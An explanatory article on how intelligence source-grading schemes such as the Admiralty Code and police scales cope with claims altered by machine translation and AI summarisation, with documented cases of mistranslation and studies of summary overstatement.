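# Grading the reliability of AI-mediated sources in intelligence and open-source analysis

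## What source grades record and where AI enters

Intelligence analysts for armed forces, police forces, governments and companies gather claims and judge which are probably true. They rarely see the events themselves, and the accounts they rely on reach them through several people. To help readers weigh such an account, many agencies attach a source grade, a short code for how far to trust the source and how likely the reported item is to be true. The best known is the Admiralty Code, which NATO uses and which consists of a letter followed by a number.

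Claims now also pass through software before they reach the analyst. An AI intermediary is a program that transcribes, translates, summarises or retrieves a claim somewhere between the original source (the person, document or recording in which the claim first appeared) and the analyst. Each such step is a layer. People disagree about whether a code meant for agents and ships can also express the doubt that a program adds. The answer depends first on what the code records.

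### How a report reaches an analyst

The US Army's manual for staff who question human sources, *FM 2-22.3 Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006), describes the most formal version of the path from source to report. A collector interviews the source and, for each military position or site the source describes, notes when the source learned of it and whether through hearsay or personal experience. The collector then writes a report, which must include everything the source said and clearly mark the collector's own comments. A team leader, a management team and two further offices review the report in turn before it enters the wider intelligence community. Urgent text can go to units in danger ahead of these reviews, but it is labelled "unevaluated information, not finally evaluated intelligence".

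Open-source intelligence (OSINT), which draws only on publicly or commercially available information, usually has no such chain. No collector interviews the person who posted a video, and nobody records whether that person saw the event or heard about it. The analyst starts from the post or from a program's output based on it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's intelligence doctrine, *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2024), describes the next stage. Staff collate, interpret and evaluate incoming items, often in parallel. Interpretation includes decrypting and translating intercepted messages. Evaluation is the appraisal of quality, and it produces the grade. Translation and grading therefore belong to separate activities, an arrangement that made sense when the translator was a trained colleague.

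Evaluation rates the source and the information separately, because a trustworthy source can pass on something false. *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* notes that the source may be sincerely mistaken or under enemy control. A source with a poor record can also provide sound information. If one score covered both, the source's reputation would raise the rating of a bad report or lower that of a good one. The ratification draft of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* therefore tells analysts to consider the two independently. In experiments, many people do not keep the two ratings independent.

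### The Admiralty Code

The blog pangearesearch, in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, traces the code to 1939, when the British Director of Naval Intelligence wanted to sort many reports from ships, agents and allied services without writing a long caveat on each. The blog takes this from Donald McLachlan's history *Room 39* (1968). John Godfrey, the director in 1939, corresponded with McLachlan while McLachlan was writing the book. The National Maritime Museum's *Typewritten copies of correspondence between Godfrey and Donald Mclachlan* cover April 1965 to September 1967. The 1939 date may well come from Godfrey, though it reaches us through a book and a blog.

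The letter is the source reliability grade, based mainly on the source's record. The number is the information credibility grade for the individual item. NATO's definitions are in *STANAG 2511* (January 2003), a standardization agreement on intelligence reports, and the US Army's own wording is in an appendix to its collectors' manual, *FM 2-22.3* (2006). The labels below are NATO's, and the descriptions condense the two texts.

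| Letter | Source reliability | *STANAG 2511* | *FM 2-22.3* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A "tried and trusted" source | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competency; always reliable so far |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but some doubt in a particular case | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional past use; some degree of confidence | Doubt, but some valid information in the past |
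| D | Not usually reliable | Past reports "more often than not unreliable" | Significant doubt, but some valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | "Unworthy of any confidence" on past use | Not authentic, trustworthy or competent; a history of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No past use | No basis for a judgement |

| Number | Information credibility | *STANAG 2511* | *FM 2-22.3* |
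|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly from a different source than the existing information | Independent confirmation; logical; consistent with other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence not certain, but earlier reports make it likely enough | No confirmation; logical; consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour | No confirmation; reasonably logical; agrees with some other information |
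| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour | No confirmation; possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Positively contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour | No confirmation; not logical; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No known behaviour to compare it with | No basis for a judgement |

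Two of the example grades in *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* show why the letter and number need not match. A usually reliable source that supplies an improbable item gets B5, while an unreliable source whose item other sources have confirmed gets E1. An analyst should hesitate over the B5 item despite the source's reputation, but can use the E1 item without trusting its source any more than before.

People unfamiliar with source grading misread F and 6 more often than any other grades, taking them as signs of distrust. Every new source starts at F, which means the analyst has no record of its reliability, and a 6 means the analyst has nothing to compare the item with. According to pangearesearch, F6 is the most common grade in open-source work. It is also imprecise there, because an account with a verified identity and years of posts gets the same F as an anonymous account opened that morning if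 the analyst has used neither before.

The meaning of a grade varies between versions of the code. pangearesearch would give a 4 to a tip about crime in a sector where the police have no other coverage, which fits the American wording for an odd claim with no other information on the subject. Under *STANAG 2511*, a 4 requires some conflict with earlier reporting, and an item with nothing to compare it with is a 6. The ratification draft of NATO's later doctrine labels 1 "Completely credible" and drops the reference to other sources. NATO published that doctrine in June 2016, and a standards catalogue now lists the edition as inactive. The older label is more useful for grading machine output because it requires a second, independent report for a 1.

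### Two scales that record how the source knows

British police use a different system, 3x5x2, which the College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* sets out. The three source grades are 1 for reliable, 2 for untested and 3 for not reliable. To be graded reliable, a source must be competent and its past intelligence must have been true. Both people and closed-circuit television cameras can be sources. Five letters grade the item of intelligence, and two handling codes govern sharing. P permits sharing for a policing purpose, and C permits it on conditions. Older police files use a 5x5x5 system, so the College of Policing's *Intelligence report* offers help with converting between the two.

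Europol, the European Union's police agency, grades sources by letter on a 4x4 scale. A is for a source that is not in doubt or has proved reliable in all instances, B for one that has mostly proved reliable, C for one that has mostly proved unreliable, and X for one that cannot be assessed. Statewatch's *EU police intelligence handling codes* reproduces a nearly identical earlier set with D in place of X. The country that supplies the information grades it, and Europol cannot change the grade without that country's agreement. If an item arrives ungraded and no grade is agreed, Europol marks it X4. The codes are set out in the Europol Regulation, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would repeal and replace.

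On both scales the mark for the item depends largely on how the source came to know it.

| The item | British 3x5x2 | Europol 4x4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy not in doubt | no separate grade | 1 |
| The source knows it first-hand | A | 2 |
| The source has it second-hand, with corroboration | B | 3 |
| The source has it second-hand, without corroboration | C | 4 |
| No means of assessing it | D | no separate grade |
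| Suspected false | E | no separate grade |

A patrol officer who sees a car outside a house grades the sighting A. If a member of the public passes on something they overheard, it gets a C, however honest that person is. Second-hand information gets a B only if separate first-hand intelligence supports it, and the College of Policing warns staff to check that this support does not trace back to the same original source.

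The Admiralty Code does not record any of this. NATO tells analysts to consider what access the source had to the information, and American collectors note whether it was hearsay, but the two-character grade shows neither. A dock worker who watched ships leave and one who heard about it in a bar can both be graded B2. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay that argues for a probabilistic treatment of intelligence reports, reports that the researchers Irwin and Mandel criticized NATO's standard for not separating primary from secondary sources.

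### The machine between the source and the analyst

In an invented example, somebody near a port records a voice message, in a language the analyst does not read, saying that a convoy "may have left" the port. One program transcribes the recording, another translates the transcript, and a third summarises the translation. The analyst reads that "the convoy left the port".

When transcription software gets a word wrong, it usually writes another plausible word, so the error looks like ordinary text. The transcript also loses most of the speaker's hesitation and tone. Most current machine translation systems are built on language models, which are AI systems that produce text by predicting what comes next. These systems generally give one fluent translation even when the original could have several meanings.

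Summarisation software shortens a long text or condenses many texts into one. Some tools copy whole sentences from the input, but a language model usually writes new ones, so the analyst may be reading words that nobody in the original material used. A retrieval-augmented system answers an analyst's question by searching for documents and using a language model to write a reply from them, often with links. The program therefore determines which documents the analyst learns about as well as how their contents are worded.

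The convoy message raises the question of whether the person at the port was right and the separate question of whether the English sentence matches what that person said. The second question is about faithfulness. An output is faithful if it contains only what its input contains, whether or not the input is true, so a perfect translation of a lie is faithful. Hallucination is content in an output that has no basis in the input, even if that content happens to be correct. A text can also go wrong without any invented ship, date or place. In the convoy message, the words "may have" were lost at some step, which turned a guess into a statement of fact.

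Suppose the analyst now grades the sentence. The sender has been right before, so the letter is B. Convoys often sail from that port at this time of year, so the number is 2. Both judgements follow the doctrine, but the resulting B2 applies to a sentence the sender never spoke. If the ships are still at their berths, the analyst will count a miss against the sender, who only said that they might have gone. Analysts judge source reliability on past reports, so the program's mistake can lower the grade of the sender's next message, even if that message reaches the analyst intact.

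Existing doctrine addresses this kind of error. The Ministry of Defence's *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* calls it vital to evaluate whether the interpretation of a collected item, including its translation, is trustworthy or misleading. It also treats technical systems as sources whose reliability depends on what they can and cannot do. British police may likewise lower a source's grade if they lack confidence in the equipment. An analyst could try to grade a translation program in the same way. But the code has only one letter for source reliability, and the convoy sentence depends on a person and three programs, each of which can go wrong for different reasons.

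*From Unreliable Sources* makes the general point that when a single source passes something on, the receiver's information can be no more reliable than the source and the transmission allow. The Admiralty letter was designed to grade the source. The police scales come slightly closer to covering transmission, since Europol's grade 2 mentions the official who passes the item on, but they record how the source learned of the matter. If the sender watched the quay, the convoy message is first-hand on either police scale, both before and after the three programs process it. To see what happened in transmission, the analyst needs the claim's provenance, a record of where it began and what was done to it on the way, which none of the three grades contains.

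## Machine translation: how errors arise and what they have caused

The full provenance of the convoy claim would include a translation program. How much that should lower an analyst's confidence depends on the errors such programs make, which have changed. Around 2016 Google replaced a translator based on statistics from large collections of text with one that runs on a neural network, and long-time users may have noticed a substantial improvement, according to Cambridge University Press' *AI language technologies are powerful but not without limits* (2025). Bad translations from the older programs usually looked bad, but the current ones write smooth sentences whether or not the meaning is right.

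### How a program builds a sentence

Developers train a neural translator by adjusting its network, a very large set of numbers, until its output matches the human translations in millions of sentence pairs as closely as possible. The trained translator then translates a new sentence in four steps.

1. The program cuts the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words stay whole, while rare names, dialect forms and misspellings fall into fragments.
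2. It turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts each list in the light of the other tokens, so that "port" in a sentence about ships ends up with different numbers from "port" in a sentence about wine.
3. It computes a probability for every token that could open the translation, and selects one.
4. It does the same for the next token, using both the source and the words it has already written, and continues until it selects a special token that ends the text.

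The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities at each step (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × P(word 3 | source, words 1 and 2) × …

A language model translates in much the same way, except that the user supplies the foreign text with an instruction to translate it, and the model continues the text in English. Language models train on whole documents, whereas dedicated translators learn mainly from single sentences, a difference raised at a machine translation conference that Slator covered in *‘Don’t Be Too Scared of LLMs’, Machine Translation Pioneers Caution at AMTA*. Document-level training should help with a word such as "they", which may refer to people three paragraphs back. It probably also gives the model more scope to fill a gap with what such documents usually contain.

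The convoy message shows how machine translation can drop a sender's doubt. Suppose the sender's language marks doubt with one short particle, and the program has written "The convoy". It then calculates probabilities for the next word: 45 per cent for "left", 35 per cent for "may" and 20 per cent for "has" (invented figures). If it takes the most likely word, it writes "left" and can easily finish the sentence with "the port". The reader sees a grammatical sentence, "The convoy left the port", with no sign that "may" was almost as likely as "left". Many systems build several partial sentences and choose among them at the end, which makes this error less common but does not rule it out.

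The calculation always yields some next word, so the text stays fluent even when the program cannot interpret the source. A clear source sentence largely determines the translation, but a dialect form that hardly occurred in the training material has very little influence, so the next word depends mostly on the words already written and the general patterns of English. The output does not mark a passage as illegible unless somebody has asked for this. A figure of 45 per cent for "left" reflects what followed similar text in the training material, and does not mean that "left" would be the correct translation 45 per cent of the time.

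### Why the same text can come out differently

Language models often draw the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. At temperature T the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the convoy sentence contains "may" in 35 per cent of runs. At 0.5, the probabilities of the three options become roughly 55, 34 and 11 per cent. As T approaches zero, the probability of "left" approaches 100 per cent.

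The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, says in *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism Vs FBIS/BBCM* that newer translation tools can change the meaning of a passage each time they run, from "grain" to "gas" to "weapons". The post gives neither the source sentence nor the number of runs, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often. It compares these tools with the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign media for the US government, and with BBC Monitoring. Both services refined their translations over several rounds and put fidelity first, because the significance of a diplomatic statement can depend on the difference between "no" and "never".

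Running a translation several times is an easy but weak test. With the invented figures above and a temperature of 1, an analyst who translated the message three times would see no "may" in any version in about 27 per cent of cases (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65). Agreement between runs shows only that the program strongly favours one translation, which may be wrong.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the output more consistent but not more accurate. Companies also update their programs, so a translation made in March may not be reproducible in June. The file should include the source text, the exact output, the name of the program and the date, because the English alone is not enough to check the translation.

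### Errors that change what a report claims

Most translation mistakes do an analyst no harm. *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022) classifies the ones that do. It defines an error as critical when the meaning departs drastically from the source and could mislead someone in a way that bears on health, safety, law, money, religion or reputation. Five of its categories come from a 2021 contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which evaluates translation programs every year. These are toxicity (abuse or violence that appears, disappears or changes), health and safety risks, names, negation or sentiment, and numbers together with dates and units. Al Sharou and Specia add one category for garbled instructions, including changed pronouns, and another for any other critical change. In any category, the program may mistranslate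 something, delete it, or insert something that is not in the source.

The table matches the errors that matter most to intelligence work to these categories. The rows on negation, names, numbers and roles use real output from Google Translate, Bing or Systran that Al Sharou and Specia collected. The rows on dialect and invented content use cases described below, and the examples in the other two rows are made up.

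| What changes | Original | Machine translation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Branches of a restaurant "ALSO not serve pork" | They "ALSO serve pork" | Negation |
| Names | The verb "IS", typed in capitals | "Islamic State" | Names |
| Numbers | "two and a half times" the limit | "double" the limit | Numbers |
| Who did what to whom | A reader is killing the planet | "May the damn planet kill you" | Toxicity |
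| Certainty (made up) | The convoy "may have left" | The convoy "left" | Other |
| Dialect | A colloquial "good morning" | "hurt them" | Toxicity |
| Coded term (made up) | "The wedding is on Thursday", meaning an attack | "The party is on Thursday" | None |
| Invented content | "We are Mohammad Deif's men" | "And we will return to Muhammad" | Names |

The taxonomy has no category for changes in certainty. Al Sharou and Specia told their annotators to flag only errors with catastrophic consequences, so an annotator who found "left" in place of "may have left" might not mark it. Whether that error is catastrophic depends on whether somebody is about to act on the convoy's position, which an annotator cannot know.

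Coded terms pose the opposite problem, because a good translation can destroy them. If "wedding" stands for an attack, the English should keep "wedding" and leave the interpretation to an analyst who knows the group. A general reader wouldn't object if a program translated the word as "party", but a search for the group's usual word would then miss the message. Imminent, a translation company's publication, raises a related concern in a comparison of ChatGPT and Google Translate on a 2022 case from Mali. There the danger was that presumed intent replaced the literal wording.

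Informal writing causes many of these failures. Al Sharou and Specia ran the same 100 English comments through the three programs into Arabic and found that missing punctuation, odd capitals, disguised swear words and slang all caused errors. Missing pronouns matter most for an analyst. An English reader would understand that the subject of a comment beginning "didn't forget, just been busy" is "I". Bing translated it into Arabic as "he didn't forget", and Google as the command "don't forget". Only Systran kept the first person. Many languages routinely drop the subject, so a program translating into English has to supply one, and the meaning of an intercepted message may depend on whether it chooses "I", "he" or "they".

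Professional translators judged the output in Chinese, Italian and Arabic, and on average found a critical error in about 28 of the 100 sentences in Chinese, 31 in Italian and 50 in Arabic. These figures don't indicate the error rate on a typical report today, because half of the sentences were chosen for features likely to cause trouble and the programs date from the winter of 2021–22. The programs also translated from English, while most analysts in English-speaking services need translation into English. The findings on agreement among the translators may still apply. They largely agreed on whether a sentence contained a critical error, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they had to name the type of error, the scores fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. Since trained people classified these errors inconsistently even with both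 texts in front of them, analysts would probably find it hard to apply a grading scheme that requires them to record the type of translation error.

### An arrest and a car search

On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself smiling next to a bulldozer at a building site in the West Bank settlement of Beitar Illit. Facebook translated his caption, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and the police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and that the police discovered their mistake only during the interrogation and then released him. Facebook acknowledged that its systems had made an error, in a statement that appears in The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook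 Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'*.

The caption was a single word, roughly *ysabbihhum*, a colloquial wish that God may give people a good morning. Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) tried to explain the error. One found a rare dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack by morning". Another pointed out that changing one letter gives a verb for slaughtering, and a third that a similar word without one of the letters can mean "hurt" in some contexts. These are guesses from outside the company, but all are consistent with a program that was given an unfamiliar colloquial form and translated it as if it were some other word.

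The photograph contributed as much to the error as the caption. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the picture seemed to support the false translation. An analyst who applied the Admiralty Code correctly could have made the same mistake in grading the post's credibility, because "attack them" beside a bulldozer fit a known pattern. The photograph was genuine, but it could not show whether the translation was accurate.

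In a Kansas case, the translation went in the other direction, from an official to a suspect. At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, for driving with a suspended registration. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen. Wolting asked to search the car, thought he heard Cruz-Zamora say yes, and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

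Wolting testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate gave "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" for the first, and translated that Spanish back as "Can I find the car". *Buscar* means to look for something. An interpreter testified that the translation was literally correct but was not the question Wolting meant to ask. She counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora indicated he had not understood. Nobody could establish what he had agreed to, because the in-car camera recorded his answers but nothing recorded what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen.

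On 4 June 2018 the US District Court for the District of Kansas, in *United States of America v Omar Cruz-Zamora*, excluded the drugs from evidence. The government argued that Wolting had relied on the program in good faith, and cited a 2017 ruling from Texas in which a judge had accepted a similarly imprecise "Puedo buscar". The Kansas court distinguished that case because the Texas officer had first asked in English and pointed at the trunk, and the driver had opened it, which was separate evidence that he understood. The court also thought that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to learn a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search without a warrant. Staff who question human sources through a translation program run a similar risk of misunderstanding, since a true answer to a garbled question can go into the report as a false answer to the intended one.

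### Posts from the war in Gaza

X (formerly Twitter) has a built-in translation button that runs on Google Translate. During the war that began in October 2023, many people used it to follow posts in Hebrew and Arabic, and used automated accounts that dubbed or subtitled videos on request. Some of the resulting errors reached large audiences.

The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a message in Hebrew that mentioned *Otef Aza*, the "Gaza Envelope", an area of Israel next to the Gaza Strip. Google's translation gave "Gaza Strip", so he appeared to English readers to be calling for the colonisation of Gaza. This caused outrage, which continued for some time after Google corrected the translation.

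An error in the opposite direction attracted much less attention. A post quoted a recording of a 15-year-old Palestinian girl who said, in Arabic, "Uncle, they are shooting at us". The translation button produced "Uncle, they beat us up", which still describes an attack but omits the gunfire.

The video tools dropped or distorted names that an Arabic speaker following the war would have recognised. A released Palestinian prisoner chanted "We are Mohammad Deif's men", naming the commander of Hamas's armed wing. One tool, EzDubs, translated this as "And we returned to Muhammad", and another, TranslateMom, as "And we will return to Muhammad". A woman's daily trips to the Netzarim Corridor, a zone the Israeli army had set up in Gaza, became trips to "this bed" in one version and to "AL-Tarim" in the other. An analyst could search the English transcripts for "Deif" or "Netzarim" and find neither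 recording.

It is not always clear whether a machine caused a translation error. The Israeli army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, showed a handwritten sheet from a children's hospital in Gaza and described it as a list on which guards had written their names. Arabic speakers quickly pointed out that it showed the days of the week. The army attributed the mistake to a translation error and did not name any program. In a later trial, the image feature of Google Translate translated 38 of the sheet's 55 Arabic words correctly. It translated one Wednesday as "Dimensions" and one Friday as "Hummus", and several of its other errors look like surnames, such as "Al-Hamid" for a Thursday and "AL-Ahmad" for a Sunday. The trial shows how a program could have turned the days of the week into a list of names, but not that one did. A person with poor Arabic could have made the same mistake.

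The X translations also changed after people had read them. Itamar Ben-Gvir, Israel's national security minister, referred to a man who had just died by a Hebrew nickname for dark-skinned people. X first translated the word as a racial slur and, some hours later, as the nickname "Kushi", while other posts containing the same word were still translated with an offensive English term. Someone had apparently changed the translation of that one post. Anyone who had cited the first translation without saving a copy could no longer prove what it had said.

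These examples all became known because they caused a public dispute or somebody contested them, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the translate button fails. They do show that it fails on the names and verbs an analyst would put in a report.

### Two ships or two comrades

Human linguists make errors of this kind too, sometimes with far worse consequences. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats in the Gulf of Tonkin. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), re-examined the intercepted communications in an internal article, declassified in 2005, and concluded that no attack took place that night.

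The NSA sent Washington a version of one intercepted message in which the North Vietnamese reported having "sacrificed two ships", which sounded like an account of that night's supposed battle. A field station's version described the loss of two comrades, which would fit a real clash two days earlier. Hanyok also found that the NSA had passed on orders to some boats as preparations for military operations, when the boats were salvaging craft damaged in that clash. By the time of Hanyok's findings, President Lyndon Johnson had ordered air strikes on North Vietnam, and Congress had passed the resolution under which he widened the war.

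The translators knew Vietnamese, but they worked under pressure and had strong expectations of what the messages would contain. Hanyok did not attribute the false picture to translation alone, since the agency had also left out most of the intercepts that contradicted it. He could detect the discrepancy decades later because a second translation from the field had survived. An analyst who reads a single machine translation and discards the recording has no second version to consult.

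### How good translation is now

General-purpose language models have overtaken many dedicated translation programs. In the 2024 WMT contest, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in nine of eleven language pairs. The organisers, Tom Kocmi and colleagues, nonetheless subtitled their findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. In 2025 they covered 30 language pairs, had people judge the translations for about half of them, and chose harder texts because the old ones no longer separated good programs from very good ones. On well-edited text in widely used languages, a current model usually gives an analyst the right meaning.

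*Lost in Translation* (Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) tested four translation programs on posts from underground cybercrime forums, a task closer to an analyst's work. It compared GPT-4, Google Translate, DeepL and a small free model from Mistral on 400 posts in each of Arabic, German, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese (DeepL did not yet support Vietnamese). For each language, one native speaker with expertise in the subject ranked the translations without knowing which program had produced them. GPT-4 was the most reliable overall. It coped with spelling mistakes and abbreviations, and sometimes made a post more readable than the original. Google Translate occasionally cut Arabic posts short. The Mistral model added or left out content and sometimes explained its instructions instead of translating. None of the four handled slang consistently.

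The researchers then checked whether translation made later analysis less accurate. An automatic classifier that sorted posts by type of crime did almost equally well on GPT-4's English translations and on the originals. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, it scored 0.84 on the translations and 0.85 on the originals for Spanish, and 0.92 and 0.91 for German. One of the researchers also labelled 300 translated posts in each language by hand. These labels matched those native speakers had given the originals in 93 per cent of cases, and most disagreements were about what the poster intended, which was unclear in either language.

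This is the best case in the literature here for relying on translated material, and it holds for sorting posts. A post's whole vocabulary usually shows whether it offers stolen access or asks for help with software, so a lost "may" or a wrong pronoun does not change the label. An intelligence report may depend on that one word. Agreement varied from 89.6 per cent in Spanish to 96.3 per cent in German, but most German posts belonged to no crime category, which makes agreement easier. The experts compared the programs with one another, not with a human translator, so the test cannot show how much an agency would lose by replacing its linguists. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may well do better on slang.

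Machine translation does worse on headlines, according to older figures collected in *When Machine-generated Mistranslation on Social Media Becomes Misinformation* (Al Sharou, 2025). A 2022 study of English headlines that Facebook had translated into Tamil found that 20 per cent of the general and ambiguous ones misrepresented the original, as did 30 per cent of the sarcastic and specialised ones. Sarcasm and headline shorthand are hard for any translator. Al Sharou also cites a sentence arguing that "we cannot burden people with a carbon tax", which was translated into Chinese as a refusal to impose the tax in order to lessen people's burden. She calls this a complete reversal, which seems too strong, since both versions reject the tax. But the translation changed the stated reasoning, and an analyst profiling the speaker would have recorded the wrong motive. Al Sharou accepts that mistranslations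 with severe consequences may be rare among the many posts that people read in translation.

Translation quality drops further in languages with little written material online. Colonel Jared Bindl, the science and technology officer of US Africa Command, said in August 2025 that AI had a big impact on translation but might not be focused on such languages, according to NTSA, an American military training association. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, relays a similar warning from Australia's accreditation body for translators. Output in these languages may be incoherent, and even fluent output can contain errors that only someone who knows the language can detect. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes how its linguists document and appeal asylum refusals caused by mistranslated case files.

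These results make it hard to give a translation program a single reliability letter. The same program may deserve something like a B on a German news article and a D on a Levantine Arabic greeting or a Pashto voice note. Even within one message, it may get the verb right and the name wrong. One letter would average over these differences and overstate the program's reliability most where its translations are weakest.

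### Whether to rely on it

*The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs*, by Michal Rahimi (Foreign Policy Research Institute, June 2026), makes the sceptical case. Machine translation is attractive because Britain and the United States lack military linguists. In 2016 fewer than 500 people across Britain's armed forces had a professional working command of a foreign language. US guidelines call for at least 80 per cent of special operations forces to have a minimum level of proficiency, but only three of the Army's eight active-duty formations met the target in 2023. Rahimi grants that language models keep a natural voice over long texts. But they suffer from bias and hallucination, do badly in languages with little training material, and miss cultural nuance, so Rahimi wants both countries to recruit and train linguists for intelligence and other high-stakes work.

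The shortage of linguists is also an argument for using machine translation. If no linguist is available, the alternative is usually an unread message, and a rough translation of 10,000 posts may be more useful than a perfect translation of 50. Mischinger and colleagues have the better evidence on this point, because they measured how translation affects the sorting. They also agree with Rahimi more than their headline result suggests, since they too conclude that expert human judgement remains essential for high-quality labelling and for assessing translations. They still disagree about which tasks count as high-stakes, which is hard to settle before anyone has read the message.

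The Kansas court's distinction offers a practical starting point. Analysts can use machine translation to find the sentence that matters, then have someone who knows the language read the original before anyone acts on it. At Beitar Illit this would have taken an Arabic speaker a few seconds. The rule protects against false alarms much better than against missed warnings, because when "they are shooting at us" is translated as "they beat us up", or Deif's name is missing from the transcript, nothing in the English prompts anyone to call a linguist. Reducing those misses means having linguists read some of the messages that look unimportant, which is difficult for services already short of linguists.

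## Summarisation: what is dropped and what is made stronger

An agency that has translated 10,000 posts still lacks the time to read them, so the next program often summarises them. A language model summarises much as it translates, one token at a time, but with an instruction such as "summarise this in three sentences". A sentence missing from a complete translation is a mistake, but a summary has to leave out most sentences, and nothing in the model's calculation shows which ones a particular reader needs.

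If several documents fit into the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the software usually combines them and asks for a single summary. If they do not fit, it can have the model summarise each document and then summarise the summaries, so each claim can be altered twice. Some tools first run a search and pass only the highest-ranked documents to the model. If five documents repeat a claim and a sixth disputes it, a typical summary would lead with the claim because it appears five times in the input. The sixth document may come from a much better source, but the input does not show this unless it includes the source's grade, and even then the summary may not reflect it.

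### Addition, omission and strengthening

The familiar error is hallucination, where a summary adds something that is not in the source, such as an invented ship's name. A summary can also omit something the reader needed, or strengthen a claim by stating it more firmly than the source did, as when "may have left" becomes "left".

An analyst can catch many additions by searching the source for them. If the summary invents a ship, the search finds nothing. If the summary strengthens a claim about a convoy and a port, the search finds a sentence about the same convoy and port, and an analyst in a hurry may take that as confirmation. Analysts can't catch omissions this way, because the summary contains nothing to search for.

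To grade an item, an analyst needs to know who the source is, whether that person saw the event or heard about it, and which other reports contradict the item. Summaries that omit details or strengthen claims also remove this information, because a reader can follow the story without it.

A model may also weaken a claim. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of how training models to behave well affects their summaries, scores each summary on whether it keeps the document's central claim or changes, weakens, corrects or avoids it. Some of these claims are deliberately false. Correcting a false claim spoils a summary of enemy propaganda, even if an ordinary reader might welcome the correction, because the analyst wants to know what the enemy claimed.

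### Three reports and one sentence

Suppose an agency holds three reports about the convoy, all invented here.

| Grade | Source | Time | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | The sender of the voice message, near the port | Monday, 22:00 | The convoy "may have left" |
| C3 | A shopkeeper who heard it from a customer | Tuesday, 07:00 | The ships have gone |
| A4 | A harbour pilot on the quay | Tuesday, 10:00 | Four of the six ships are at their berths |

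The pilot's report is graded A because the pilot has an excellent record, and 4 because it conflicts with the two earlier reports. A program condenses all three reports into "Local sources report that the convoy has left the port."

Two local people did report a departure, so nothing in that sentence is invented. But it omits the "may", the customer, both days, the pilot's report and all three grades. "Local sources" also covers the pilot, who reported nearly the opposite.

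An analyst who has only this sentence cannot grade it properly. No single letter fits sources graded A, B and C, and F would be wrong because the agency has a record for each of them. The plural "sources" looks like confirmation, so the analyst may give the sentence a 1 or a 2. With all three reports, the same analyst might conclude that two ships sailed on Monday night and four stayed, and would give the departure of the whole convoy a 4 or worse. Averaging the old grades would not help, because each was given for a different claim. The sender's B2 was for "may have left", the shopkeeper's C3 for a rumour and the pilot's A4 for four ships still in port.

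A better summary would read: "The convoy may have left on Monday night (B2) and a shopkeeper heard that it had gone (C3), but a pilot saw four of the six ships in port at 10:00 on Tuesday (A4)." That takes 34 words instead of 10. The extra length is trivial for three reports but unworkable for 300, so at some scale an agency has to decide which omissions to accept.

### How often models overstate

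Scientific papers are a convenient test because their authors usually state the limits of their findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary could broaden a conclusion: extending a statement about the people studied to people in general, changing a past-tense result to the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One original reported that a diabetes drug beat a placebo over 26 weeks among young patients on specified treatments. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

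Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this type. When asked simply for a summary, DeepSeek included one in 46 of its summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and Llama 3.3 70B in 89. For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*. These did not differ significantly from the articles, but the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

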